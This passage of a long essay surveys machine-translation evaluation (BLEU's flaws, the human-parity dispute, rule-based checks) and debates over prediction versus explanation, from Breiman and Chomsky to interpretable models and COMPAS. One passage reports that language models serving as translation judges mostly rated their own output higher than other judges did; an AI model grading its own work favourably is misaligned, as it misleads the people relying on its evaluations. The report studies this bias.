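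Here *p₁* is the share of single words in the output that also occur in a reference, *p₂* is the same share for two-word runs, and so on. A repeated word or run counts only as many times as it occurs in a reference. *BP* is a penalty for short output. Without it, a system could score well by producing only a few words that were likely to match. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, then *BP* is *e^(1−r/c)* when *c* is less than *r*, and 1 otherwise.

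Suppose the reference is "the minister will not attend the meeting today", and two systems produce these (invented) translations:

- **A:** "the minister will attend the meeting today"
- **B:** "today the minister will be absent from the meeting"

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 7 of 7 | 6 of 9 |
| Two-word runs | 5 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| Three-word runs | 3 of 5 | 1 of 7 |
| Four-word runs | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
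| Length penalty | 0.87 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.52 | 0 |

Translation A scores 0.52 despite having the opposite meaning, while B has the right meaning and scores zero. This example exaggerates the problem, because developers add up the matches over a whole test set, often with several reference translations per sentence, but "not" still counts no more than any other word.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) shows how little BLEU depends on word order. It takes an 18-word translation, counting punctuation marks as words, in which ten pairs of neighbouring words match the reference translations. Cutting the translation between the words of every unmatched pair leaves eight pieces, and rearranging them never lowers the score. The pieces can be ordered in 8!, or 40,320, ways, nearly all of them nonsense. Replacing the unmatched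 words "when" and "taken" with "black" and "helicopters" wouldn't change the score.

Callison-Burch and his coauthors also found that BLEU failed in practice. In a 2005 US government evaluation of translation from Arabic, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. Across all seven entries, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in the judges' adequacy scores, but without that entry the figure was 87%. In that entry, English speakers chose among machine-made phrases and edited the result. The other six were statistical systems of the same type, and developers had tuned most of them to raise their BLEU scores. Callison-Burch wrote the published description of the top-ranked entry, so he was not a neutral observer.

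In a second experiment, Callison-Burch and colleagues trained a statistical system on only 1/64 of their data, so that its BLEU score was just above that of SYSTRAN, a rule-based system. Three judges then graded 300 sentences from each system and rated SYSTRAN far higher. Using BLEU to settle the dispute between rules and statistics would therefore have unfairly favoured statistics. Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for tracking small changes to one system or comparing similar systems, where its biases are more likely to cancel out.

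### The human-parity dispute

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to machine translations and to human ones. Bilingual raters scored the sentences one at a time.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators. The translators showed no significant preference for the human version on adequacy when they judged isolated sentences, but they significantly preferred it when they judged whole documents. Some errors are visible only across sentences, such as a company's name changing halfway through an article. Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the Chinese test texts were themselves translations from English, which tend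 to be easier to translate. On texts originally written in Chinese, the human translations were better.

A more basic weakness of Microsoft's definition is that a careless test makes parity easier to reach. If raters miss most errors, good and mediocre translations get similar scores, and the difference between the scores may not be statistically significant.

Popov and colleagues have strong evidence that this happens. In the 2024 WMT competition, raters spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage from each system and marked an average of 0.65 errors. When Popov and colleagues gave 13 professional translators as much time as they wanted, they spent a median of more than six minutes and marked an average of 4.66 errors. A third group, with less expertise than the professionals, used WMT's own grading method and still found an average of 3.34, so the professionals' different method cannot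 explain most of the gap.

The extra errors changed the comparison between systems. On the same texts, WMT's ratings left seven of the eight versions, including the human one, statistically indistinguishable, while the professionals' ratings separated the eight into seven groups. But the human translation and the best system were almost level overall, at 83.94 and 83.87 out of 100. There is now better evidence of parity for one language pair than Microsoft had in 2018, although similar averages across accuracy and fluency do not show that people and machines make the same kinds of error.

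### What has replaced BLEU

The 2022 report on WMT's yearly comparison of evaluation methods had "Stop using BLEU" in its title. Developers now mostly use neural networks trained to predict human grades, such as COMET, or prompt a large language model to grade translations. These methods can recognise a correct paraphrase, and many need no reference translation. Where WMT (2026) supplies references for testing these methods, they are machine translations that either people have corrected or a program has selected and reviewed.

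The new measures can also mislead if developers use them to choose a system's output. Many teams submit whichever of several candidate translations an automatic evaluator prefers, as Wu and colleagues did. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn that an automatic ranking may favour entries chosen this way.

WMT's organisers have made their human-judged tests harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) called for an end to easy test sets. The 2025 task used more complex texts and whole documents, and for most language pairs professional annotators marked the faulty words before giving a score. For 2026, WMT planned to have people compare translations side by side and to include all submitted systems, instead of first dropping those with low automatic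 scores.

Zouhar and colleagues instead give each example one or more rules, written by a person, about what a correct translation must get right. For the nurses, the rule is that the Czech word must not imply that they are women. A language model then checks the translation against the rules, which is easier than judging its quality in general. A model that wrongly assumes the nurses are women when translating will probably miss the same mistake when judging, unless somebody tells it what to look for.

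Checking translations against rules gives very different results from grading their general quality. On the 911 examples selected for testing, Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations passed all the rules about 40% of the time, Google Translate's less than 4%, and the human translations at least 90%, partly because contributors had to supply a translation that passed. Yet all six language models that graded general quality without the rules rated Gemini's translations above the human ones. The bilingual graders preferred the human translations even before they saw the rules.

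Models acting as general judges also tended to favour their own translations. Five of the six ranked their own work higher than the other judges did, while the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked its own lower. Checking against rules reduced the bias in all five, but somebody has to write rules for every example, and the rules cover only the errors that person thought of.

The systems could usually translate the examples correctly once the instructions described the problem. When Zouhar and colleagues added the human-written rules, the average pass rate rose from 7.3% to 89.8%. When the models wrote their own rules first, it reached only 13.0%. A user who knows that the nurses are men can therefore often prevent the error, but must first realise that their gender matters in the target language.

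### "Crummy" translation and its uses

Church and Hovy advised choosing a system's use first, because it then often becomes clear how to test the system. They thought evaluators were wrong to look for one measure of quality for every purpose. In their view, a good use sets reasonable expectations, makes economic sense and appeals to the system's intended users. It also draws on the machine's strengths without competing with people's, makes clear what the system can't do, and helps the field progress.

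Their best example is METEO, which translated Canadian weather forecasts. An early report gave it a success rate of 80%, meaning that it handled 80% of forecasts without help and passed the rest to a professional translator. The system therefore had a built-in way of catching errors, and its success rate can't be compared directly with the 45–85% reported for METAL, a system for general text. By 1991, METEO was handling 97% of some 20 million words a year without help.

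Rough machine translations turned out to be poor drafts for professionals to correct. In one Canadian government trial, translating from scratch was nearly twice as fast as using the machine and correcting its output. It was still 5% faster when the evaluators excluded the time spent running the machine, updating a dictionary and typing in the text. None of the translators wanted to keep working this way.

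Readers were much happier with raw output. From 1963 to 1973, scientists at the Euratom research centre in Italy and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States used uncorrected translations from the Georgetown system. In a survey near the end of that period, 96% said they had recommended the service to colleagues or would, although they rated 21% of the text unintelligible. 87% preferred the machine translation to a human one that took three times as long to arrive.

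That is good evidence that rough translation helped readers find out what a foreign paper was about. It isn't evidence that the translations were accurate, since people who needed a translation were poorly placed to spot a fluent error. They did know their subject, though, and laughed at mistakes such as "waterfalls" for "cascades". A patient reading translated medical instructions often doesn't know enough about the subject to catch such mistakes.

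Church and Hovy admitted that there is "a fine line between realism and fraud" in their advice, because a well-chosen use is also likely to make the system look good. As a safeguard, they required the use to have real value, which somebody has to check separately from the translation scores.

Mitchell objects that a system can look successful on such tests by shifting work onto its users. Church and Hovy had noted that readers could be persuaded to accept lower quality more easily than professional translators could. They suggested starting with a tool that put English words under the French words of an email and left the reader to work out the sentence. Mitchell argues that readers would gradually learn to do part of the translator's job, while developers called the result machine translation. She sees the same problem in DARPA's evaluations. Their head, George Doddington, wanted to test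 the "core technology" and not its effectiveness in use.

These tests also involved human translators, so Mitchell's description of them as comparing machines with machines is too strong. In the 1993 round, the organisers timed novice translators working with and without the machine. With Candide's help, the novices took about 63% as long as they did alone, and their translations scored slightly higher. In August 1994 the organisers dropped this part because the results depended on each translator's skill and on the software around the translation engine. They still compared machines with people by having graders score expert translations as well.

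Those were sensible reasons for comparing translation engines, but as a result the evaluation no longer measured how much work was left for people. In the Euratom survey, for example, satisfied readers reported that a machine-translated text took almost twice as long to read as one written in English, while a human translation took about a third longer. A fluency or adequacy score does not include that extra time.

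## Prediction and explanation as separate aims

A good translation score may be enough for someone choosing a system, but it is little help to a linguist who wants to know how translation works. Statisticians have likewise disagreed about whether a model should mainly predict new cases or explain how the data came about.

### Breiman's two cultures

*Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) is the best-known account of this disagreement. Breiman describes nature as a black box that turns inputs, such as today's weather, into an output, such as tomorrow's ozone level. A statistician may want to predict the output or to learn how nature produces it.

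Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures. Data modellers assume a form for the process that turns inputs into outputs, such as a straight line plus random noise. They estimate its parameters, check the fit and draw conclusions from the parameters. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in this group. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for any function, such as a neural network or decision tree, that predicts well on cases not used to fit it.

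Breiman's main complaint was that the data modellers' conclusions describe their model, and may be wrong about nature if the model differs from it. The usual checks often miss the difference. He once simulated data with seven inputs and gradually made the true relationship more nonlinear. The standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme.

Many different models can also fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same events. Suppose a statistician has 30 possible inputs and wants the best formula that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and many usually come within 1% of the lowest error, yet each gives a different account of which inputs matter. Neural networks have the same problem. Breiman trained a small one 100 times from different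 random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. (Other researchers have since searched such sets of equally good models for simple ones.)

His remedy was to trust the model that predicts best, even when the aim is to learn about nature. He tried this on records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting everyone survives is wrong 20.6% of the time. Logistic regression, a standard data model for yes-or-no outcomes, was wrong 17.4% of the time, and judging by its parameters, the 7th and 11th of the 19 inputs mattered most. But with only those two inputs, its error rose to 22.9%, worse than assuming everyone survives. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was wrong 12.3% of the time and ranked the 12th and 17th inputs as most important. Either of these alone gave an error of 14.3%.

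This is good evidence that the first ranking was misleading. However, the 12th and 17th inputs are highly correlated, and using both gave no better predictions than using one. A doctor cannot learn from the forest's accuracy which of them, if either, affects survival.

### Cox's and Efron's replies

The journal printed replies from several statisticians. David Cox admitted, "somewhat against the grain", that a black box can be the better choice when the new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings. But people often need predictions for different conditions. One of Cox's examples was how much cancer rates in the United States would change if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. Nobody can test a model's answer on held-back records, because the records come from a country where doctors have not made that reduction. Cox thought such predictions become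 increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

Breiman quoted this passage and wrote, "I agree." But he objected to what he took to be Cox's view, that a data model is the best answer to every problem. They accepted the same limit on pure prediction, which works for a tide table only until someone dredges the harbour, but they disagreed about how many problems fall within that limit.

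Bradley Efron replied that prediction alone is "only occasionally sufficient". A post office needs only a program that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but most statistical surveys are meant to find causes. Efron also warned that new methods tend to look better than old ones because researchers put more effort into tuning the new ones. Breiman answered that if a model predicts hardly better than a simple guess, nobody should trust conclusions about causes drawn from it. He was right, but it doesn't follow that a model that predicts well is right about causes.

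Twenty years later, the statistician Robert Kass complained in *The Two Cultures* that Breiman had judged data models by whether they represent well-established mechanisms, a standard they could never meet. A statistician can use a simplified model without believing it is literally true, and sometimes the simplified model predicts better than the true one.

### How a false model can predict better

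*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test ideas about causes, and predictive modelling as using them to predict new observations. Researchers often confuse the two. Shmueli and a colleague searched 1,072 papers from two leading information systems journals and found 52 that made claims about prediction. Only seven of those included a properly built or tested predictive model.

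To show why the aims can conflict, Shmueli splits a model's expected squared error on a new case into three parts:

*expected error = noise + bias² + variance*

The noise is the variation that would remain even if the model were correct and its parameters exact. The bias is how far off the model's predictions would be on average if it were fitted to many different samples. The variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next.

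For example, suppose houses of a certain size sell for 210 thousand on average with a garden and 200 thousand without. Individual prices vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 20 thousand, so the noise is 20², or 400. Half the houses in the data have gardens. The true model predicts a house's price from the average for houses of its kind, with or without a garden. The false model leaves out gardens and predicts every price from the average of all the sales.

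| Model and number of sales | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True model, 4 sales | 400 | 0 | 200 | 600 |
| False model, 4 sales | 400 | 25 | 100 | 525 |
| True model, 40 sales | 400 | 0 | 20 | 420 |
| False model, 40 sales | 400 | 25 | 10 | 435 |

The false model is off by 5 thousand on average for both kinds of house, so its squared bias is 25. But it averages twice as many sales, so its variance is half that of the true model. With four sales, the reduction in variance outweighs the squared bias. The two models predict equally well at 16 sales, and beyond that the true model predicts better.

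According to Shmueli, leaving a real cause out of a model is most likely to improve its predictions when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the cause has a small effect or the inputs are highly correlated. For example, a model fitted to four house sales might predict prices better if it left out gardens, even though gardens affect prices. Someone who picked that model for its predictions would wrongly conclude that gardens have no effect, which would be a poor basis for advising an owner on whether to plant one.

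This limits Breiman's rule that better prediction brings more reliable information about nature. The rule is safer with a lot of data, because variance shrinks as the sample grows and bias does not. But more data can't separate the effects of inputs that always change together, like the gardens and green doors.

Shmueli recommends that scientists report both how well a model explains and how well it predicts, partly because an opaque model can show how predictable an outcome is. If a theory predicts that outcome much less accurately than the opaque model does, the theory probably leaves something unexplained.

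### Chomsky's charge and Norvig's reply

In 2011 Noam Chomsky made a similar distinction at an MIT symposium, but with much less sympathy for prediction. Asked about statistical work on language, he said it had introduced a notion of success that was "novel in the history of science", namely "approximating unanalyzed data". In a lecture the year before, he had said that physicists do not find the laws of motion by filming falling leaves and analysing the films statistically. He conceded that such an analysis would predict what happens outside the window much better than physicists could, but his point was that nobody would call it physics.

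In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Peter Norvig expanded Chomsky's remarks into five claims and answered each:

1. Engineering success is irrelevant to science. Norvig agreed that it isn't the goal of science, but he counted it as evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right.
2. Describing facts accurately is like collecting butterflies, and only the underlying principles matter. Norvig replied that science needs both, and that most scientific work has always been the gathering of facts.
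3. Statistical models are incomprehensible. Norvig admitted that nobody can understand billions of parameters by reading them. People can still learn from where a model fails and how it improves with more data.
4. The models work in the wrong way, because speakers start from a meaning and do not look up each word in a table of probabilities. Norvig agreed that such tables can't be the whole story. But a listener has to work out from noisy sound what the speaker most likely meant, and that is a problem of probability.
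5. Statistical models have limits that prove language must be innate. The proof in question, by E. M. Gold in 1967, concerns a learner who must be guaranteed to identify a grammar perfectly from examples. Norvig replied that children do not face that task, and that in 1969 J. J. Horning proved that probabilistic grammars can be learned to within any small error.

The fifth reply is the strongest, because it removes an argument that was supposed to settle the matter. It leaves open how much is innate, and Norvig accepted that something is. His support for the second reply is weak, because it rests on his own reading of one issue of *Science*, one issue of *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes. He judged that all of the work was more about accurate modelling than insight, and admitted that he might be biased.

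The third reply involves conceding part of Chomsky's case, as one of Norvig's examples shows. In a trillion words of English text, "I before E" is right 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because of words like "science" and "species". A table of every English word would be far more accurate than either rule, but Norvig granted that such a table gives no concise insight into how spelling works.

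### Counting handshakes

Norvig's best example of what an explanation adds comes from the US Supreme Court, where each justice shakes hands with every other justice when the court meets. He gives three ways to find the number of handshakes, *h*, among *n* justices, where *n* is at most nine.

The first is *h = n(n − 1)/2*. Each of the *n* justices shakes *n* − 1 hands, and halving the total avoids counting every handshake twice. The second ranks the justices by seniority and counts, for each one, only the handshakes with more junior colleagues, which gives *h = Σ (i − 1)* for *i* from 1 to *n*. The third is a table:

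| Justices | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshakes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 28 | 36 |

The two formulas and the table give the same answer for every court of nine or fewer justices, so no test on those courts could distinguish them. If Congress adds a tenth justice, both formulas give 45 and the table has no entry.

A formula can match the whole table and still be wrong for ten justices. One such formula is *n(n − 1)/2* plus the number of ways to choose ten people from *n*. The added term is zero for nine people or fewer, but it is one for ten, so the formula gives 46 instead of 45. To know that 45 is right, one has to know why *n(n − 1)/2* works, which is that every pair shakes hands exactly once.

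That knowledge also helps when something other than the number of justices changes. If one of the nine has a broken hand, there will be 28 handshakes instead of 36. Norvig suggests adapting the first formula to hockey players, who shake hands only with the other team. Two teams of six make 36 handshakes, while the first formula would give 66 for twelve people. The table is enough for someone who only needs the answer for ordinary meetings of up to nine.

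### Bees, falling leaves and the case for Chomsky

In *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Chomsky's former student Mark Liberman wrote that he thought Norvig had mostly read Chomsky correctly. He responded to Chomsky's lecture in another post, *Straw men and Bee Science*. Chomsky had said that nobody would study how bees communicate by analysing a huge library of films of swarming bees, because real bee science relies on intricate, artificial experiments.

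Liberman pointed out that Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on bees, took it up after a laboratory scientist concluded that bees were colour-blind. Fieldwork made that hard to believe, given how bees respond to bright flowers. Von Frisch's student Martin Lindauer recorded how one bee spent its time on each day of its 25-day life. In 2005, researchers glued radar transponders to bees to see how well they follow the directions in another bee's dance, but could track only 17. Liberman suspected that bee scientists would be delighted to have thousands or millions of such tracks.

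This answers Chomsky's remark about bees, but Liberman agreed with a more careful version of the argument. He wrote that the key motive of science is explanation and that scientists often have to abstract away from raw observations.

The best defence of Chomsky starts from his complaint that statistical models approximate data without separating the causes that produced them. His example was memory, which limits how many clauses people can nest inside one another. "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" follows the rules of English grammar, but hardly anyone would say it. A model trained on ordinary text can correctly give it a very low probability without showing whether grammar or memory is responsible. To separate the two, a linguist needs artificial sentences and a theory of what each cause does. One of Liberman's readers, Dan H, compared modelling the data alone to cataloguing chemical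 reactions forever without asking about the structure of the atom.

Large collections of data can still be useful for finding explanations. Another reader pointed out that Kepler worked out the laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's observations, and Newton later explained those laws with gravity. The defence also assumes that language has a fairly small set of principles to find. Dan H noted that a scientist could reasonably doubt this, as Norvig does.

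### Language models as theories of language

In 2005 the computational linguist Martin Kay called statistical language processing an "ignorance model" because it used counts of nearby words in place of knowledge about the world. He said that people should have only the most limited expectations of it. It has done far better than that as engineering, but researchers still disagree about whether its success explains anything about human language.

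The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language because they learn grammar from text without the inborn principles that Chomsky's followers considered necessary. He also argued that the models are genuine theories of language, because they contain representations of grammar and meaning that researchers can test against what people do.

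Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz replied the same year that children learn from far less language than the models do, and that a scientific theory must provide predictions and an explanation people can interpret. They compared using language models to understand people with using aeroplanes to understand birds. Roni Katzir objected that the models do not separate what is grammatical from what is likely, which is the problem with the mouse sentence.

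Language models train on far more text than a child hears or reads. BabyLM, a text collection built to resemble what an English-speaking child might hear or read, has about 100 million words. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text for Meta's Llama 3.2 models and 18 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Piantadosi's argument is therefore good evidence against the claim that no learner could get grammar from text alone, but much weaker evidence about how children learn it.

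### Impossible languages

In 2023, Chomsky and two colleagues made the testable claim that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Many linguists believe people could not naturally acquire a language with certain kinds of rules, such as a rule that marks a verb by counting four words ahead. If a model learns such languages just as easily as real ones, it cannot help explain why human languages lack these rules.

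Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They altered the BabyLM text in various ways and trained five new models from scratch on each version. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule, and others reversed all or part of the sentence. A third group used a marker to show whether the verb was singular or plural. The version closest to English put the marker right after the verb, as in "He clean S his very messy bookshelf", while an impossible version put it four words later.

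Kallini and colleagues measured perplexity on 10,000 test sentences throughout training. The models learned the versions closest to English more efficiently, and those trained on random shuffles did worst. In a separate test, models trained with the marker next to the verb assigned a lower probability to a misplaced marker than models trained on the counting rules did. The models still developed orderly internal solutions to the counting rules, so these rules were harder to learn but not impossible.

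The perplexity gaps for fixed rules are more informative than the gap for random shuffles. Shuffling every sentence differently makes the text itself less predictable, so even a perfect model would have a higher perplexity. A fixed, reversible rule doesn't have this effect, because someone who knew the rule could turn every sentence back into English.

Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the experiments do not compare impossible languages with languages whose rules depend on phrases. This is a serious problem for the marker test, because "right after the verb" is also a rule about word positions, and the impossible version differs from it only in distance.

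Later experiments gave mixed results. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) tested the same model, GPT-2, with much the same method on nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. In most cases it learned the real language and its impossible version about equally easily, and sometimes it learned the impossible one more easily. The reported computing time suggests that each version was trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the English result clearly did not hold in general. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) again found that GPT-2 did worse on impossible languages, but found little difference for LSTMs, an older type of neural network.

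Jia and colleagues tested larger models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a perplexity 5.5% higher on partly reversed English than on normal English, while the gap for the 14-billion-parameter model was 2.9%. For sentences shuffled by a fixed rule, the gap fell from 21.8% to 17.0%. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages. But these models had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text, so they may have learned to decode altered English rather than learning an impossible language as a first language.

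*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that learning even some impossible languages is enough to rule the models out as accounts of human learning. That would follow if people cannot learn the same languages, but nobody can test this by raising a child on an impossible language such as shuffled English. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) describes the human evidence as much narrower, mostly about how the brain's language networks respond to impossible structures. If the models preferred real languages, that would not prove much either. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) points out that such a preference would be unsurprising, because people designed these models to learn real languages.

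In *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who worked on the 2024 experiments, reject both the view that language models can teach linguists nothing and the view that the models make linguistic theory unnecessary. In their view, the models are working examples of learners that pick up grammar from use, and linguists can experiment on them.

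Mahowald and Kanishka Misra had already done an experiment of this kind, which would be impossible with a child. They removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a BabyLM-sized collection of text and trained new models on the rest. The models still scored the missing construction above scrambled versions of it, apparently because they had generalised from related phrases such as "a few days". This finding about what a learner can get from a known set of sentences came from controlling the data, much as Chomsky recommends, and could not have come from observing that the models write fluent English.

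## Whether accuracy must be paid for with explainability

Following Breiman's advice to use whichever model predicts best means giving up interpretability only if no interpretable model predicts equally well. Many AI researchers assume this is usually the case, and speak of a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The claim that accuracy must be traded for explainability has to be about one task at a time. It means that the most accurate model anyone could build for a task would beat the most accurate interpretable one by enough to matter. The interpretable model can't be the more accurate of the two, since it is also a model someone could build. The fact that chatbots are opaque and loan scorecards are readable doesn't support the claim, because they do different jobs.

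Nobody knows the true *A* or *B*. Researchers compare the best models they have tried, so the measured gap can be negative, and it changes whenever someone invents a better method of either kind.

A weaker claim is that interpretable models take more work to build. Even if that is true, a hospital that can do the extra work doesn't have to give up any accuracy.

### The pneumonia study

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. The project measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect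 model scores 1. The networks scored 0.86 on one dataset, where logistic regression scored 0.77, but led by only about 0.02 on another.

The project also tried a program that learns readable rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. But a model that used this pattern to decide who could go home would send home patients with asthma, whose lower death rate depended on being admitted.

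Testing on held-back patients would not have exposed the problem, since the asthmatic patients among them had received the same intensive care.

The researchers were sure the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They could have repaired it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could find and change.

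Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets with a newer kind of additive model. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, with 46 inputs for each patient. The model has the form

*log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)*

Each *fⱼ* is a curve for one input, such as age, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a map of the joint effect of two inputs. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and ten maps, so a doctor could look through all 56. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

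| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The measured accuracy gap on the pneumonia data was close to zero. The scores differ by at most 0.015, and some of that may be chance because the test set has only about 470 deaths. The table omits the old neural networks, but their lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put them at about 0.86, level with the additive model. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, also describes the two as equally accurate.

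The asthma pattern was visible in the new model's second graph. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason, and the 1990s team had noticed neither pattern. A doctor can delete or redraw such a graph. Deleting the asthma graph would probably lower the model's AUC slightly, because asthma does predict survival in the records, so anyone who judged the model only by its test score would think the repair had made it worse.

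Even a readable model has limits. Somebody has to recognise that a pattern is wrong, which was easy for asthma because the pattern contradicted what doctors knew. Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether a jump in risk at age 86 came from the way doctors treat very old patients or from a quirk of the model. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, so doctors could follow the few that mattered most for one patient but would be unlikely to read them all.

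### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case against relying on opaque models and explaining them afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which appeared in a journal in 2019, argues roughly as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model in every case. If it did, people could use the explanation and throw the model away.
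2. So the explanation is sometimes wrong about the model, and the people relying on it can't tell when.
3. For many high-stakes decisions, an interpretable model would be about as accurate.
4. So developers should build the interpretable model instead.

Premise 1 is convincing for explanations that imitate the whole model in simpler form, but it doesn't apply to every explanation. For example, "With 3,000 more in income, you would have got the loan" can be exactly true without being a substitute for the model. Premise 3 matters most, because without it the first two show only that opaque models have a drawback, which might be worth accepting for accuracy.

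Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its formula is a trade secret. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted their own model to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the scores depended on race even after controlling for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that their model was only an approximation. If COMPAS uses age in a more complicated way than the journalists assumed, race could appear to matter without being an input.

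Her alternative is a short list of rules that a computer found in the same data:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, and a defendant can see and object to them. Similarly, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

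The COMPAS example shows that courts gained no accuracy from the secrecy, but it is weaker evidence about opaque models in general. COMPAS is opaque because a company keeps its formula secret, and that formula may be quite simple. Arrests are also hard to predict with any method, so a powerful model is unlikely to do much better than a simple one.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin wrote with David Carlson, goes further. It says it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever requires an opaque model, and that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable one. If so, the shortage of good interpretable models for some tasks may partly reflect a lack of effort.

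### The Rashomon set

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that premise 3 is often true. It builds on the Rashomon effect that Breiman described. The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best:

*R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }*

Here *F* is the class of models, *L* is the error, *f\** is the model in *F* with the lowest error, and *ε* is the margin. If the best model is wrong 10% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model in *F* that is wrong at most 11% of the time. With 1,000 test cases, chance alone typically moves an error rate of 10% by about one point, so insisting on the top-scoring model may gain nothing.

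Rudin argues that if the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains at least one interpretable model. This assumes that interpretable models are spread throughout *F*. In 2022, Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr made the argument precise by proving that if every complicated model has a simple one close to it, a large enough Rashomon set must contain a simple model. In later work they argued that noisy outcomes make the set larger, which would explain why simple models do well on court and medical records.

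Without the assumption about how simple models are spread, the existence of many models with about the same accuracy proves little about whether one of them is simple. Breiman got 32 solutions with about the same error by retraining one network, but all of them were neural networks. Searching the whole set of such models is also usually impossible. Similar scores from very different methods are a hopeful sign, but settling the matter for a given task requires building an interpretable model and testing it.

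### Comparisons on tables of data

Researchers have mostly tested this trade-off on *tabular data*, meaning data in rows and columns, such as patient records. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's early finding that simple models often reached over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which opaque models were more accurate than interpretable ones, but by a limited margin. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there was no strict trade-off.

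That conclusion now needs qualifying, because opaque methods have improved a great deal since. The best current evidence comes from a public leaderboard that *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) set up with 51 datasets. One of its measures is the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is below a given method's error, averaged over the datasets, so a lower figure is better. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a recent version of the leaderboard with 99 entries.

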